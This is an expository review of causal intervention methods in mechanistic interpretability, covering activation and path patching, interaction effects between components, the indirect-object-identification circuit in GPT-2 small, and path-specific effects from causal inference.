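# Second-order and path-specific interventions for measuring causal structure in neural networks

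## What clamping one component measures and what it misses

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers, and training, not a programmer, sets its millions or billions of weights. Researchers therefore know every step of the calculation but not what procedure the steps amount to. One way to find out is to overwrite some of the network's activations (the intermediate values it computes on a particular input), run the rest of the calculation, and compare the new output with the old one. Clamping means holding an activation at a chosen value in this way.

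Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that researchers can measure and set the variables of a neural network with perfect precision, which they can't do with weather, brains or economies. The standard experiment is a first-order intervention, which clamps one component at a time, such as a single neuron. Even with perfect precision, it can show no effect for a component that matters a great deal, because another component compensates or because two effects of the same component cancel. Two families of methods are meant to address this problem. Path-specific interventions pass a change only along chosen paths through the network. Second-order interventions measure how two components act together, or how the effect of changing an activation depends on the activation's value.

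### The transformer as a causal graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. That vector starts off a running sum called the residual stream, one for each token position. Layer after layer, the model's components read from the stream and add their outputs back to it. Ignoring some details of order within a layer, the stream after layer l is

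z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(l) the output of its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, or logit, for each token that could come next.

Only attention heads move information between token positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including it, then takes the dot product of the query with each key to get a score. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to combine information from those positions and adds the result to the current position's stream. An MLP layer works on each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through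 a nonlinear activation function, and writes the result back to the stream.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats this calculation as a causal graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow runs from one component to another if the second takes the first one's output as input. Later components read a stream that contains everything earlier ones have added, so a component typically has an arrow to each later layer and another directly to the output. In the definition that Geiger and colleagues use, clamping a variable in the graph means replacing the function that computes it with a constant. Everything upstream stays the same, and everything downstream is recomputed from the new value.

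### Clean runs, corrupted runs and the choice of value

Studying how a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" requires a comparison with another prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure as three runs. The clean run uses the prompt under study, and the researcher saves its activations. The corrupted run uses a matched prompt with a different answer, here "The Colosseum is in" with the answer "Rome". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt, but the researcher clamps one component to its value from the clean run. If the answer moves back towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The usual metric is the logit difference, the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", rescaled so that 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run.

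This is activation patching, and it also works in the other direction, with a corrupted value placed into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first version denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour needs it, so a component can pass either test and fail the other.

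Both versions detect only what differs between the two prompts. If the answer to one prompt is Angela Merkel's country and the answer to the other is Joe Biden's, patching can find the components that track which leader is named, but not those that encode that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

Ablation doesn't need a second prompt. The researcher clamps the component to zero, or to its average over a dataset, to remove its contribution. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) records that practice differs between projects. Opinions differ too, and one objection is that zeros and averages push the model into states that no real input would produce. Zero is also an arbitrary choice, since nothing in training makes it mean "absent".

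*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these choices on one scale. It takes the component's two natural values for a pair of prompts with opposite answers, and measures any clamped value by where it falls on the line through them. The clean value is at +1, the other prompt's value at −1 and the midpoint at 0. Swapping in the other prompt's value always gives −1, but setting the component to zero or to its dataset average gives a different position for each prompt. Two researchers who both "remove" the same head may therefore be removing different amounts of it. The way of corrupting the prompt matters too. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high when they corrupted the prompt with random noise as when they swapped in another name.

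### Total, direct and indirect effects

The vocabulary for these measurements comes from statistics. A standard example is a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots directly, through its chemistry, but also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of clots. A trial that compares women who take the pill with women who don't measures the total effect, in which the effects of the two routes partly or wholly cancel. Holding pregnancy fixed isolates the direct route. The indirect route is harder to isolate because there is no variable on the direct route to hold fixed.

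Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, avoided this problem by leaving the treatment at its old value and setting the intermediate variable to the value it would have had under the new treatment. Any resulting change in the outcome comes through the intermediate variable. The same idea extends to any chosen set of paths. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, defines a path-specific effect as how much a change in the cause would change the outcome if only that path transmitted it. Suppose X acts on Y along X → Z → W → Y, while X also feeds W directly and Z also feeds Y directly. Clamping Z or W would block the path we want to measure. Pearl instead changes the inputs each variable receives, so that W gets the new Z but the old X, and Y gets the new W but the old Z.

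With human patients this is mostly a thought experiment, since nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, but a network can be run both ways. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure how much of that change passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and clamped the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man".

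That experiment is activation patching. Vig and colleagues treat the word in the prompt as the cause and the neuron as a mediator, so they call the result an indirect effect. McGrath and colleagues treat the component itself as the cause and call the same kind of measurement its total effect, which is more convenient for studying what a component does. In this usage, a component's total effect is the change in the output when researchers clamp it and let everything downstream respond. Its direct effect is the change in the output due to its own contribution to the final sum, with every other component held at its original value. Its indirect effect is the change that reaches the output through later components.

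If the scale factor in the final rescaling stays fixed, the logits are a sum of terms, one per component. The direct effect of clamping a component is the change in its own term, so measuring it takes no extra run. The indirect effect is the change in all the other terms, so the two effects add up to the total. Pearl showed that they need not add up in nonlinear systems generally. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the next word, because only an attention head can carry its output to the position where the model makes the prediction.

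### Four examples with two components

How a total effect can mislead is easiest to see with two components and a little arithmetic. Let A and B both equal 1 in the clean run, and let removing one mean clamping it to 0. The cost of a removal is the amount by which the output Y falls. The removal interaction is then

cost of removing both − cost of removing A − cost of removing B.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, apply the same formula to pairs of attention heads.

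| Output | Intact value of Y | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Removal interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = min(1, A + B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Y = A × B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Y = A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Y = A − B, where B copies A | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

When Y = min(1, A + B), either component alone is enough to produce the full output. Removing one at a time therefore shows no effect for either, and a researcher who drops every component with no effect would drop both and lose the whole output. When Y = A × B, removing either component eliminates the output, so each appears to be worth all of it, and the two measured effects add up to twice the actual output. Single-component tests measure both contributions correctly only when Y = A + B. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call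 these patterns OR, AND and ADDER gates.

In the fourth case, A raises the output Y by 1 directly and lowers it by 1 through B. Clamping A to 0 also sets B to 0, so Y stays at 0 and A's total effect is zero. But both routes are active. Clamping A while holding B at 1 lowers Y by 1, and letting the change reach Y only through B raises Y by 1. McGrath and colleagues call this pattern erasure. It requires only addition, subtraction and copying, so a test of total effect can miss an active component even in a linear network.

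The removal interaction in that last row is +1, the same as for a pair of backups, even though B doesn't back A up. It is positive because B has nothing to copy once A is removed. Similarly, in a simple chain where B copies A and Y equals B, removing A, B or both lowers Y by 1, so the interaction is −1, the same as for A × B. A pairwise test can show that two components don't act independently, but not whether they combine at some later point or one feeds the other. A path-specific test can distinguish these cases. If B is held at its clean value, which cuts the connection from A to B, clamping A leaves Y unchanged in the chain but still lowers it by 1 in the product.

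Patching in both directions is an easy way to recover some of what clamping one component misses. If A and B are both 0 in a corrupted run, restoring either one brings back the whole output of min(1, A + B), so denoising finds both members of an OR gate, while noising finds neither. Noising, rather than denoising, finds both members of an AND gate such as A × B. Chen and colleagues build a search method on this difference. They sort connections in GPT-2 small into AND, OR and ADDER gates according to which direction detects them, then remove either one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, the second removal adds little to the effect of the first. For OR gates, a single removal has little effect, and for ADDER gates, removing two connections has a clearly larger effect than removing one. Part of this follows from the sorting, since a connection only counts as OR if noising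 failed to detect it. The AND result is better evidence because the sorting does not guarantee that a second removal will add little.

Their analysis assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, and the remedy weakens when gates feed other gates. Suppose Y = min(1, A + B) × C, with all three components at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Corrupting A in the clean run doesn't change Y, because B is still 1. Restoring A in the corrupted run doesn't change Y, because C is still 0. Both directions therefore miss A, as they do in the erasure example, where Y is 0 whatever the value of A.

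### Where transformers produce these patterns

The residual stream itself only adds contributions together. The components that read from it combine them in other ways, mostly through four operations.

The softmax in attention is one source of redundancy between components. Suppose a head compares two tokens, and two earlier components each add 5 to the score of the first token, giving it a lead of 10. The first token then gets 99.995% of the attention. Removing either contribution only lowers this to 99.3%, while removing both lowers it to 50%. The two components are therefore near-perfect backups for each other, although neither was built as a backup.

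An attention score is a query-key product, so it behaves like A × B. If one component writes what the head uses as its query and another writes the matching key, the score needs both.

An MLP neuron's activation function can behave like either an AND or an OR gate. A common activation function outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. If A and B are each 1 when a component is present and 0 when it is missing, applying this function to A + B − 1 gives 1 only when both components are present, which is AND. Applying it to 1 − A − B and subtracting the result from 1 gives min(1, A + B), which is OR. Many newer models use gated MLP layers, which also multiply two signals together.

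Finally, normalisation makes each component's effect depend on what the others write. The model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size before each layer and again before computing the final scores. Removing a component can therefore change the right answer's score even if that component wrote nothing in the answer's direction. For example, if a stream holds 3 units in the answer's direction and one component has written 4 units at right angles to it, the stream's length is 5, and dividing by that length leaves 0.6 in the answer's direction. Without that component, the length is 3 and the result is 1.

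In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.2 (3B) translates English words into French. They used gradients to pick 16 neurons in attention heads that were expected to raise the score of the correct translation, then changed a sample of them by varying amounts. The score didn't rise or fall linearly with these amounts, and some of the neurons lowered it. When they changed pairs of neurons from different layers, the best strength differed between the two, so no single multiplier suited both.

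Other results suggest simpler behaviour. Vig and colleagues compared the effect of clamping all attention heads at once with the sum of the separate effects, and the two differed by at most 11.3%. This doesn't rule out large interactions, because positive and negative ones can cancel in the sum. The two prompts in each pair also differed by only one pronoun, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that for smooth functions, the interaction between a component and the routes around it shrinks as the gap between the two runs shrinks.

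Ahmad and colleagues also found mostly straight dose-response lines. They varied the dose on one or two neurons that carry a true-or-false judgement, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and measured how much each of 81 later units (single neurons or directions) contributed to the answer. Within the range of natural values, a straight line fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses with R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes opposed the original neurons, much as B opposes A in the erasure example, so single removals remain hard to interpret even where the lines are straight.

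### Three meanings of "second-order"

Papers in this field use "second-order" for three different things, and a result about one of them needn't carry over to the others.

The removal interaction measures whether the effect of component A depends on whether component B is present. Gong and colleagues use it for joint intervention. Researchers measure it with finite changes, removing A alone, B alone, and then both. Some authors subtract in the opposite order, so the interaction is negative for backups and positive for components that need each other.

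In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), "second-order" refers to curvature. Attribution patching saves time by estimating a clamp's effect from the gradient of the output at the current activations. If the clamp would change the activations by δ, the leading error in this linear estimate is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. This error can arise with a single component. If Y = A² and A = 1, the gradient is 2, so the estimate is that setting A to 0 will lower Y by 2. Y actually falls by only 1, and the second-derivative term accounts for the whole difference.

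Curvature overlaps with joint intervention because the entries of H that involve two different components describe how those two interact. For A × B the relevant entry is 1, which matches the size of the removal interaction. But derivatives describe only the function's behaviour very close to the current state. At A = B = 1, the function min(1, A + B) is flat, so all its first and second derivatives are zero, yet removing both components reduces the output to 0. A correction based on curvature at that point would miss the backup, which only shows up under a large enough joint change.

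The remaining sense of "second-order" describes the route by which a component affects the output. In work on the neurons of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, an effect is second-order if it passes through exactly one later layer of components before the output. Such a two-step effect does not measure curvature or interaction. If A feeds B, B feeds Y and every step is linear, A has a two-step effect on Y even though all second derivatives are zero.

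### How the number of experiments grows

Single-component tests are popular mainly because there are few of them. A model with n components needs only n such tests, but it has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ possible subsets. With 10 components, there are 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets, and it is easy to test them all. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) fits 45 pair terms alongside its 10 single effects.

GPT-2 small, which is often studied because it is small by current standards, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Measuring all 10,296 pairs of its 144 heads is feasible, although each measurement has to run over many prompts. Measuring every subset is not, because there are about 2 × 10⁴³ of them. There are also too many paths to measure. A path from the bottom of the model to the top can go through any of the 12 heads in each layer or skip the layer, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, possibilities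 without counting MLP layers or token positions. For finer units, even the pairs are too many to measure, since the model's 36,864 MLP neurons form about 680 million of them.

Testing every combination of components is therefore rarely feasible, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) recommends starting with the measurements that take the least compute, checking their predictions against interventions not used to make them, and adding interactions only if the prediction errors show they are needed. This works if the check includes the combinations that matter. With min(1, A + B), researchers would find no errors if they never removed A and B together.

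Prior knowledge reduces the number of evaluations much further. Gong and colleagues remove one suspected group of heads and then retest every other head. For a group of three in GPT-2 small, this means testing 141 heads with and without the group, or 284 evaluations including the two shared baselines. The method requires a good reason to suspect those three heads in advance.

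## The name-finding circuit in GPT-2 small: patching one connection at a time

The reason to suspect three particular heads in GPT-2 small came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They claim that a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components and connections, carries out this behaviour. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, most of which they found with path patching, a technique that changes what one component passes to another while leaving the first component's other effects alone.

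The missing word is the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled at random from lists of 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, enough to make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

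A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The heads in the circuit carry out roughly these steps. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before it was "John" |
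| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | Pass on the same information, but attend to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The last word, "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
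| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | The last word | Lower the score of the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10, 10.2, 11.9, 11.2, 9.7 | The last word | Contribute little until the name movers are gone, then replace much of their work |

Induction heads depend on previous-token heads. An induction head attends to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. It can find that position because a previous-token head has already marked it with the preceding word.

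### Four runs for one connection

Ordinary activation patching can show that the S-inhibition heads matter, but not which later heads they act on. Path patching can show this because the researcher chooses both a sender and a receiver. The sender is one attention head. The receiver can be the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, or the queries, keys or values of one or more later heads. A head's values hold the information it copies from the positions it attends to.

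The method needs a corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues used the same template with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name occurs twice there, so the prompt has no single right answer. Testing one connection then takes four runs:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the clean prompt and save every activation.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender clamped to its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their clean values. Recompute the MLP layers and the normalisation. Record what the receiver's query, key or value becomes.
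4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back to normal. Insert the recorded query, key or value into the receiver, let everything after it respond, and read the logit difference.

Freezing the heads in the third run blocks the indirect routes. If the sender also feeds an intermediate head that feeds the receiver, the intermediate head keeps its clean output and doesn't transmit the change. But this run's output can't be used to measure the connection. The receiver's output is frozen too, so its changed query can't affect the logits, and the sender's corrupted output is still in the residual stream, where it can affect them directly. The fourth run removes both problems. The sender has its clean output again, so the only remaining effect of the corrupted prompt is the sender's change to the receiver's query. Any change in the logit difference must have come through the connection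 from sender to receiver.

This is Pearl's method applied to a single connection. When the receiver is the final residual stream, only the logit calculation follows, so the third run already produces the result. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The first two runs can be reused across senders, so each additional sender takes two more runs.

Because the method recomputes the MLP layers, it counts a path from the sender through an MLP layer to the receiver as a direct connection. In this study, a head's "direct effect on the logits" therefore includes its effect through later MLP layers as well as the change in its own term of the final sum. Wang and colleagues accepted this because they were studying how information moves between words, and only attention heads can move it.

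Counting MLP layers as part of the connections between attention heads would hide the main step on other tasks. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 32. They treated each MLP layer as a separate component, so they could patch the direct route from MLP 10 to the logits without patching the route through MLP 11. They found that attention heads pass the starting year to the late MLP layers, which do the comparison. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years after the starting year.

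### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They used the final residual stream as the receiver and each head in turn as the sender. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had much effect. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so in the intact model those two heads reduce the preference for the right answer.

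Because the size of a head's effect doesn't show what the head does, Wang and colleagues also examined the heads' attention and outputs. The three helpful heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more attention they put on a name, the more they raised its score. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at the position of a name, passed it through a head's value and output weights as if the head attended to nothing else, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two harmful heads passed the same test with the sign reversed.

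Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". The name movers' values seemed only to copy the name, and their keys at "Mary" come from early in the sentence, before anything distinguishes the giver from the receiver, so the researchers concentrated on the queries. Path patching identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 as influencing these queries. Patching all four connections at once moved the name movers' attention towards the first "John".

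These S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with ordinary activation patching. They clamped the four heads to values from prompts in which the repeated name was different, the two names had swapped places in the first clause, or both.

| Name information | Original position information | Inverted position information |
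|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Each entry is the logit difference after patching. Inverting the position information lowers this difference by 4.4 to 4.9 regardless of how the name information is patched, so the two signals hardly interact. Position has the larger effect. When both are inverted, the logit difference favors "John" almost as strongly as it originally favored "Mary".

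The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, so an earlier head must have moved that information to the second. Path patching to their values found four such heads. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first, and the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after the first. Patching these four heads with outputs that carried the wrong position produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs with a different name but the right position produced less than 8% of it. Path patching to the keys of the induction heads then found the previous-token heads. A similar search on the keys of the S-inhibition heads found the remaining three heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns are harder to interpret.

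If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as the trace suggests, then repeating the other name too should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the clauses raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered it to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

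A larger model provides better evidence that the trace found something real. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the procedure on GPT-2 medium and found the same kinds of heads connected in the same way. One difference was that GPT-2 medium's negative name mover lowers the score of the repeated name, which helps. They then tested the model on naming the colour of an object from a list, which it got right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on this task but too unselective to be useful. Adjusting four attention heads to make the circuit behave as it does on the name task raised accuracy to 93.7%.

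### The heads that appeared after a knockout

Most steps in the circuit involve several heads doing similar work, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They removed the three they had found all at once by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts that used the same template but contained three different names. They didn't average over the original prompts because that would have kept the information that some name occurs twice.

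The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching to the logits in the damaged model. Heads that had contributed slightly to the right answer were now the main contributors. The negative name movers had weakened, and one of them, 10.7, now favoured the right answer. Wang and colleagues kept the eight heads that had effects above 2% and didn't already belong to another group, and called them backup name movers. They describe this selection as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, 11.2 favours "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

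They suggested that the backups might come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but they didn't test this. Later measurements confirm the effect, but its cause is still unsettled. Gong and colleagues found that the direct contribution of head 10.6 rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of the later heads were already counteracting the name movers and stop doing so when the name movers are removed.

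Removing single heads and measuring the total effect would have given a very different circuit. An appendix to the 2022 study reports the effect of removing name movers from the circuit one after another. Removing 9.9 lowers the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26, a loss equal to about a tenth of the full model's score. Removing 10.0 as well lowers it to 1.91, and then removing 9.6 raises it to 2.11. A researcher relying on such tests would have judged each name mover to be minor and seen almost no reason to include the backups. The negative name movers would have seemed to hurt performance on the task.

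Joint removal alone would not have been enough either, because the 5% drop by itself suggests that the three name movers hardly matter. Measuring direct effects showed that these heads write most of the answer in the intact model, and measuring those effects again after the joint removal revealed the backups.

The MLP layers show a similar gap between single and joint removal. Removing any single MLP layer other than the first had little effect, but removing the other eleven together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. Wang and colleagues did not investigate whether these layers back each other up or each contribute a little. They left all the MLP layers in place in their other experiments, so the 26-head circuit describes what attention does in this task when the MLP layers are working.

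### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The backup heads made it hard to say when a circuit is finished, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference after mean-ablating all the heads left out.

Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. A simpler circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three hard-to-interpret heads scored better, with a gap of only 0.1. Faithfulness can't detect missing backup heads because they contribute little while the name movers are present.

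Completeness addresses this by removing heads from the circuit and from the model together. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Take the earlier example Y = min(1, A + B) and a proposed circuit that contains only A. It is perfectly faithful, since A alone gives an output of 1. But if K is A, the circuit's output drops to 0 while the model's stays at 1, so the score is 1 and B's absence shows.

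Completeness is in fact a removal interaction under another name. Let R be all the heads outside the circuit. "C without K" is then the model with both K and R removed, and a little algebra gives

F(M without K) − F(C without K) = [F(M) − F(C)] + removal interaction of K and R.

The first term on the right is the faithfulness gap. The second is how much more the heads outside the circuit matter once K is removed. So a circuit is complete if it is faithful and no part of it interacts strongly with the heads outside it.

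A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups such as all the name movers, and sets built up one head at a time to make the score as large as possible. The circuit did well on the first two kinds, where the simpler circuit clearly failed. The third kind, their strictest test, showed that the circuit is incomplete, with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Since the faithfulness gap accounts for only 0.46 of this, the interaction with heads outside the circuit must be at least 2.63 in size. One of the sets this search found consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. That combination isn't an obvious one to remove, and Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret it.

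The minimality test checks for the opposite mistake, including heads that do nothing. For each head, there must be some set K of other heads such that, after removing K, also removing the head changes the circuit's score. Every head passed, with a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. The test is easy to pass, especially as the researchers could choose a different K for each head. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 changed the score by only 0.04, and only after the researchers had removed all the name movers and negative heads.

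All three criteria average over prompts that the model nearly always gets right, so they give little information about its errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the same 26 heads on the model's mistakes. Under mean ablation, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.956, where 1 is the full model. The circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors and gave the right answer on the rest. Faithfulness fell to 0.644 when they replaced the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with values from individual three-name prompts instead of averages.

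Zhang and colleagues then searched for components missing from the circuit. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a word position raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on a separate set of prompts, and lowered agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. In one case they traced, the restored heads acted through the name movers' keys, the route that Wang and colleagues had set aside as unlikely to carry much information about the task.

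### A small test case that researchers still use

Some of the circuit reported in 2022 may be particular to this one trained network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. All six solve the task at least 98.9% of the time. In each of the five, exactly one pair of heads is enough to carry the answer from one prompt to another, but in GPT-2 small no single head or pair is enough.

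Even so, it remains the standard test case in 2026, largely because so much is known about it. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) released a software library with thirteen methods for finding circuits, seven of which they have so far validated only on this task in GPT-2. *Beyond Patching* (2026) covers eleven tasks and uses this one to study how many paraphrases of each prompt its method needs. Researchers have also used the known head groups to check claims about whole sets of paths and to measure how heads act together.

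Because this circuit is well known, an AI agent that appears to discover its heads may only be recalling them from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 correctly lists heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers and 10.7 as a negative name mover, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues, most of whom were at Redwood Research.

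## Induction heads in a two-layer model: testing claims about whole paths

Path patching, as Wang and colleagues used it, tests one connection at a time, from a chosen sender to a chosen receiver. An explanation of a behaviour usually involves many connections and the claim that the rest of the network can be ignored. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the technique to test a whole explanation at once. The researcher lists the paths from input to output that the behaviour is supposed to depend on, feeds a different prompt into all the other paths, and measures how much the output changes. If the list is right, the output should hardly change.

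The main test case was the textbook account of induction heads, which explained 28% of what two such heads contribute in a small transformer.

### One copy of the input for every path

Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. After the first layer the stream holds f₀(x) + x, so the network computes

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times because there are four paths from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each appearance its own label:

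G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Here x₀ skips both layers, x₁ passes through f₀ only, x₂ passes through f₁ only, and x₃ passes through f₀ and then f₁. When all four inputs are the same prompt, G_T gives exactly the original output. This rewriting turns the causal graph into a tree by copying every component whose output goes to more than one place, until each copy feeds only one other component and each path starts from its own copy of the input.

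Suppose a researcher thinks that f₁ ignores whatever f₀ writes, so that the x₃ path doesn't matter. Let r be the reference prompt, the one under study, and c a counterfactual prompt. The test computes

f₁(f₀(c) + r) + f₀(r) + r

and compares it with G(r). Ordinary activation patching can't run this test. Clamping f₀ to its value on c would also change the second term, and clamping f₁ would change its response to both of its inputs.

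The number of paths doubles with every layer added to this example, but the computation doesn't have to, because all the unimportant paths receive the same c and the software can compute f₀(c) once and reuse it. Using a single c also keeps the activations more realistic. If three components do the same job and a later one averages their outputs, one counterfactual prompt gives an average that the network could produce in normal use, while three different prompts might give one that would never otherwise occur.

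To score a claim, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define the average unexplained effect (AUE). Let G_H(r, c) be the output with r in the paths claimed to matter and c in the rest, and let δ be some measure of the difference between two outputs. Then

AUE = average of δ(G(r), G_H(r, c)) over many pairs of prompts.

The average total effect (ATE) is the same quantity with c in every path, and

proportion explained = 1 − AUE/ATE.

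A claim that every path matters scores 100% by definition, and a claim that none does scores 0%. A bad enough claim scores below zero. The score can overstate the quality of an explanation when the model is usually right and very confident, because replacing the whole prompt then makes its predictions far worse, and even a poor explanation looks good by comparison.

This is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. G_H(r, c) is the outcome when the change from r to c travels only along the supposedly unimportant paths, so the claim being tested is that those paths have no effect. In their study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues instead changed a component that might matter and looked for a large effect.

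### Why clinical trials can't measure many path effects

Pearl left open the question of which path-specific effects researchers can estimate from experiments on people. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) answered it in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, using an example about the AIDS drug AZT. AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and all three affect survival. To study whether the antibiotics interfere with AZT, one might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia would then need two values at once, the value with AZT for its direct effect on survival and the value without AZT for its effect on antibiotics.

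Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. The change under study reaches this variable and then continues to the outcome along one path but not another. They prove that when there is a recanting witness, no set of experiments is enough to determine the path-specific effect in general.

The proof uses two populations that respond identically to every experiment but have different path-specific effects. In a simplified version, each population has three equally large groups of patients, and treatment changes a variable R as follows.

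| Group | R in population 1 (untreated → treated) | R in population 2 (untreated → treated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 2 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| 3 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

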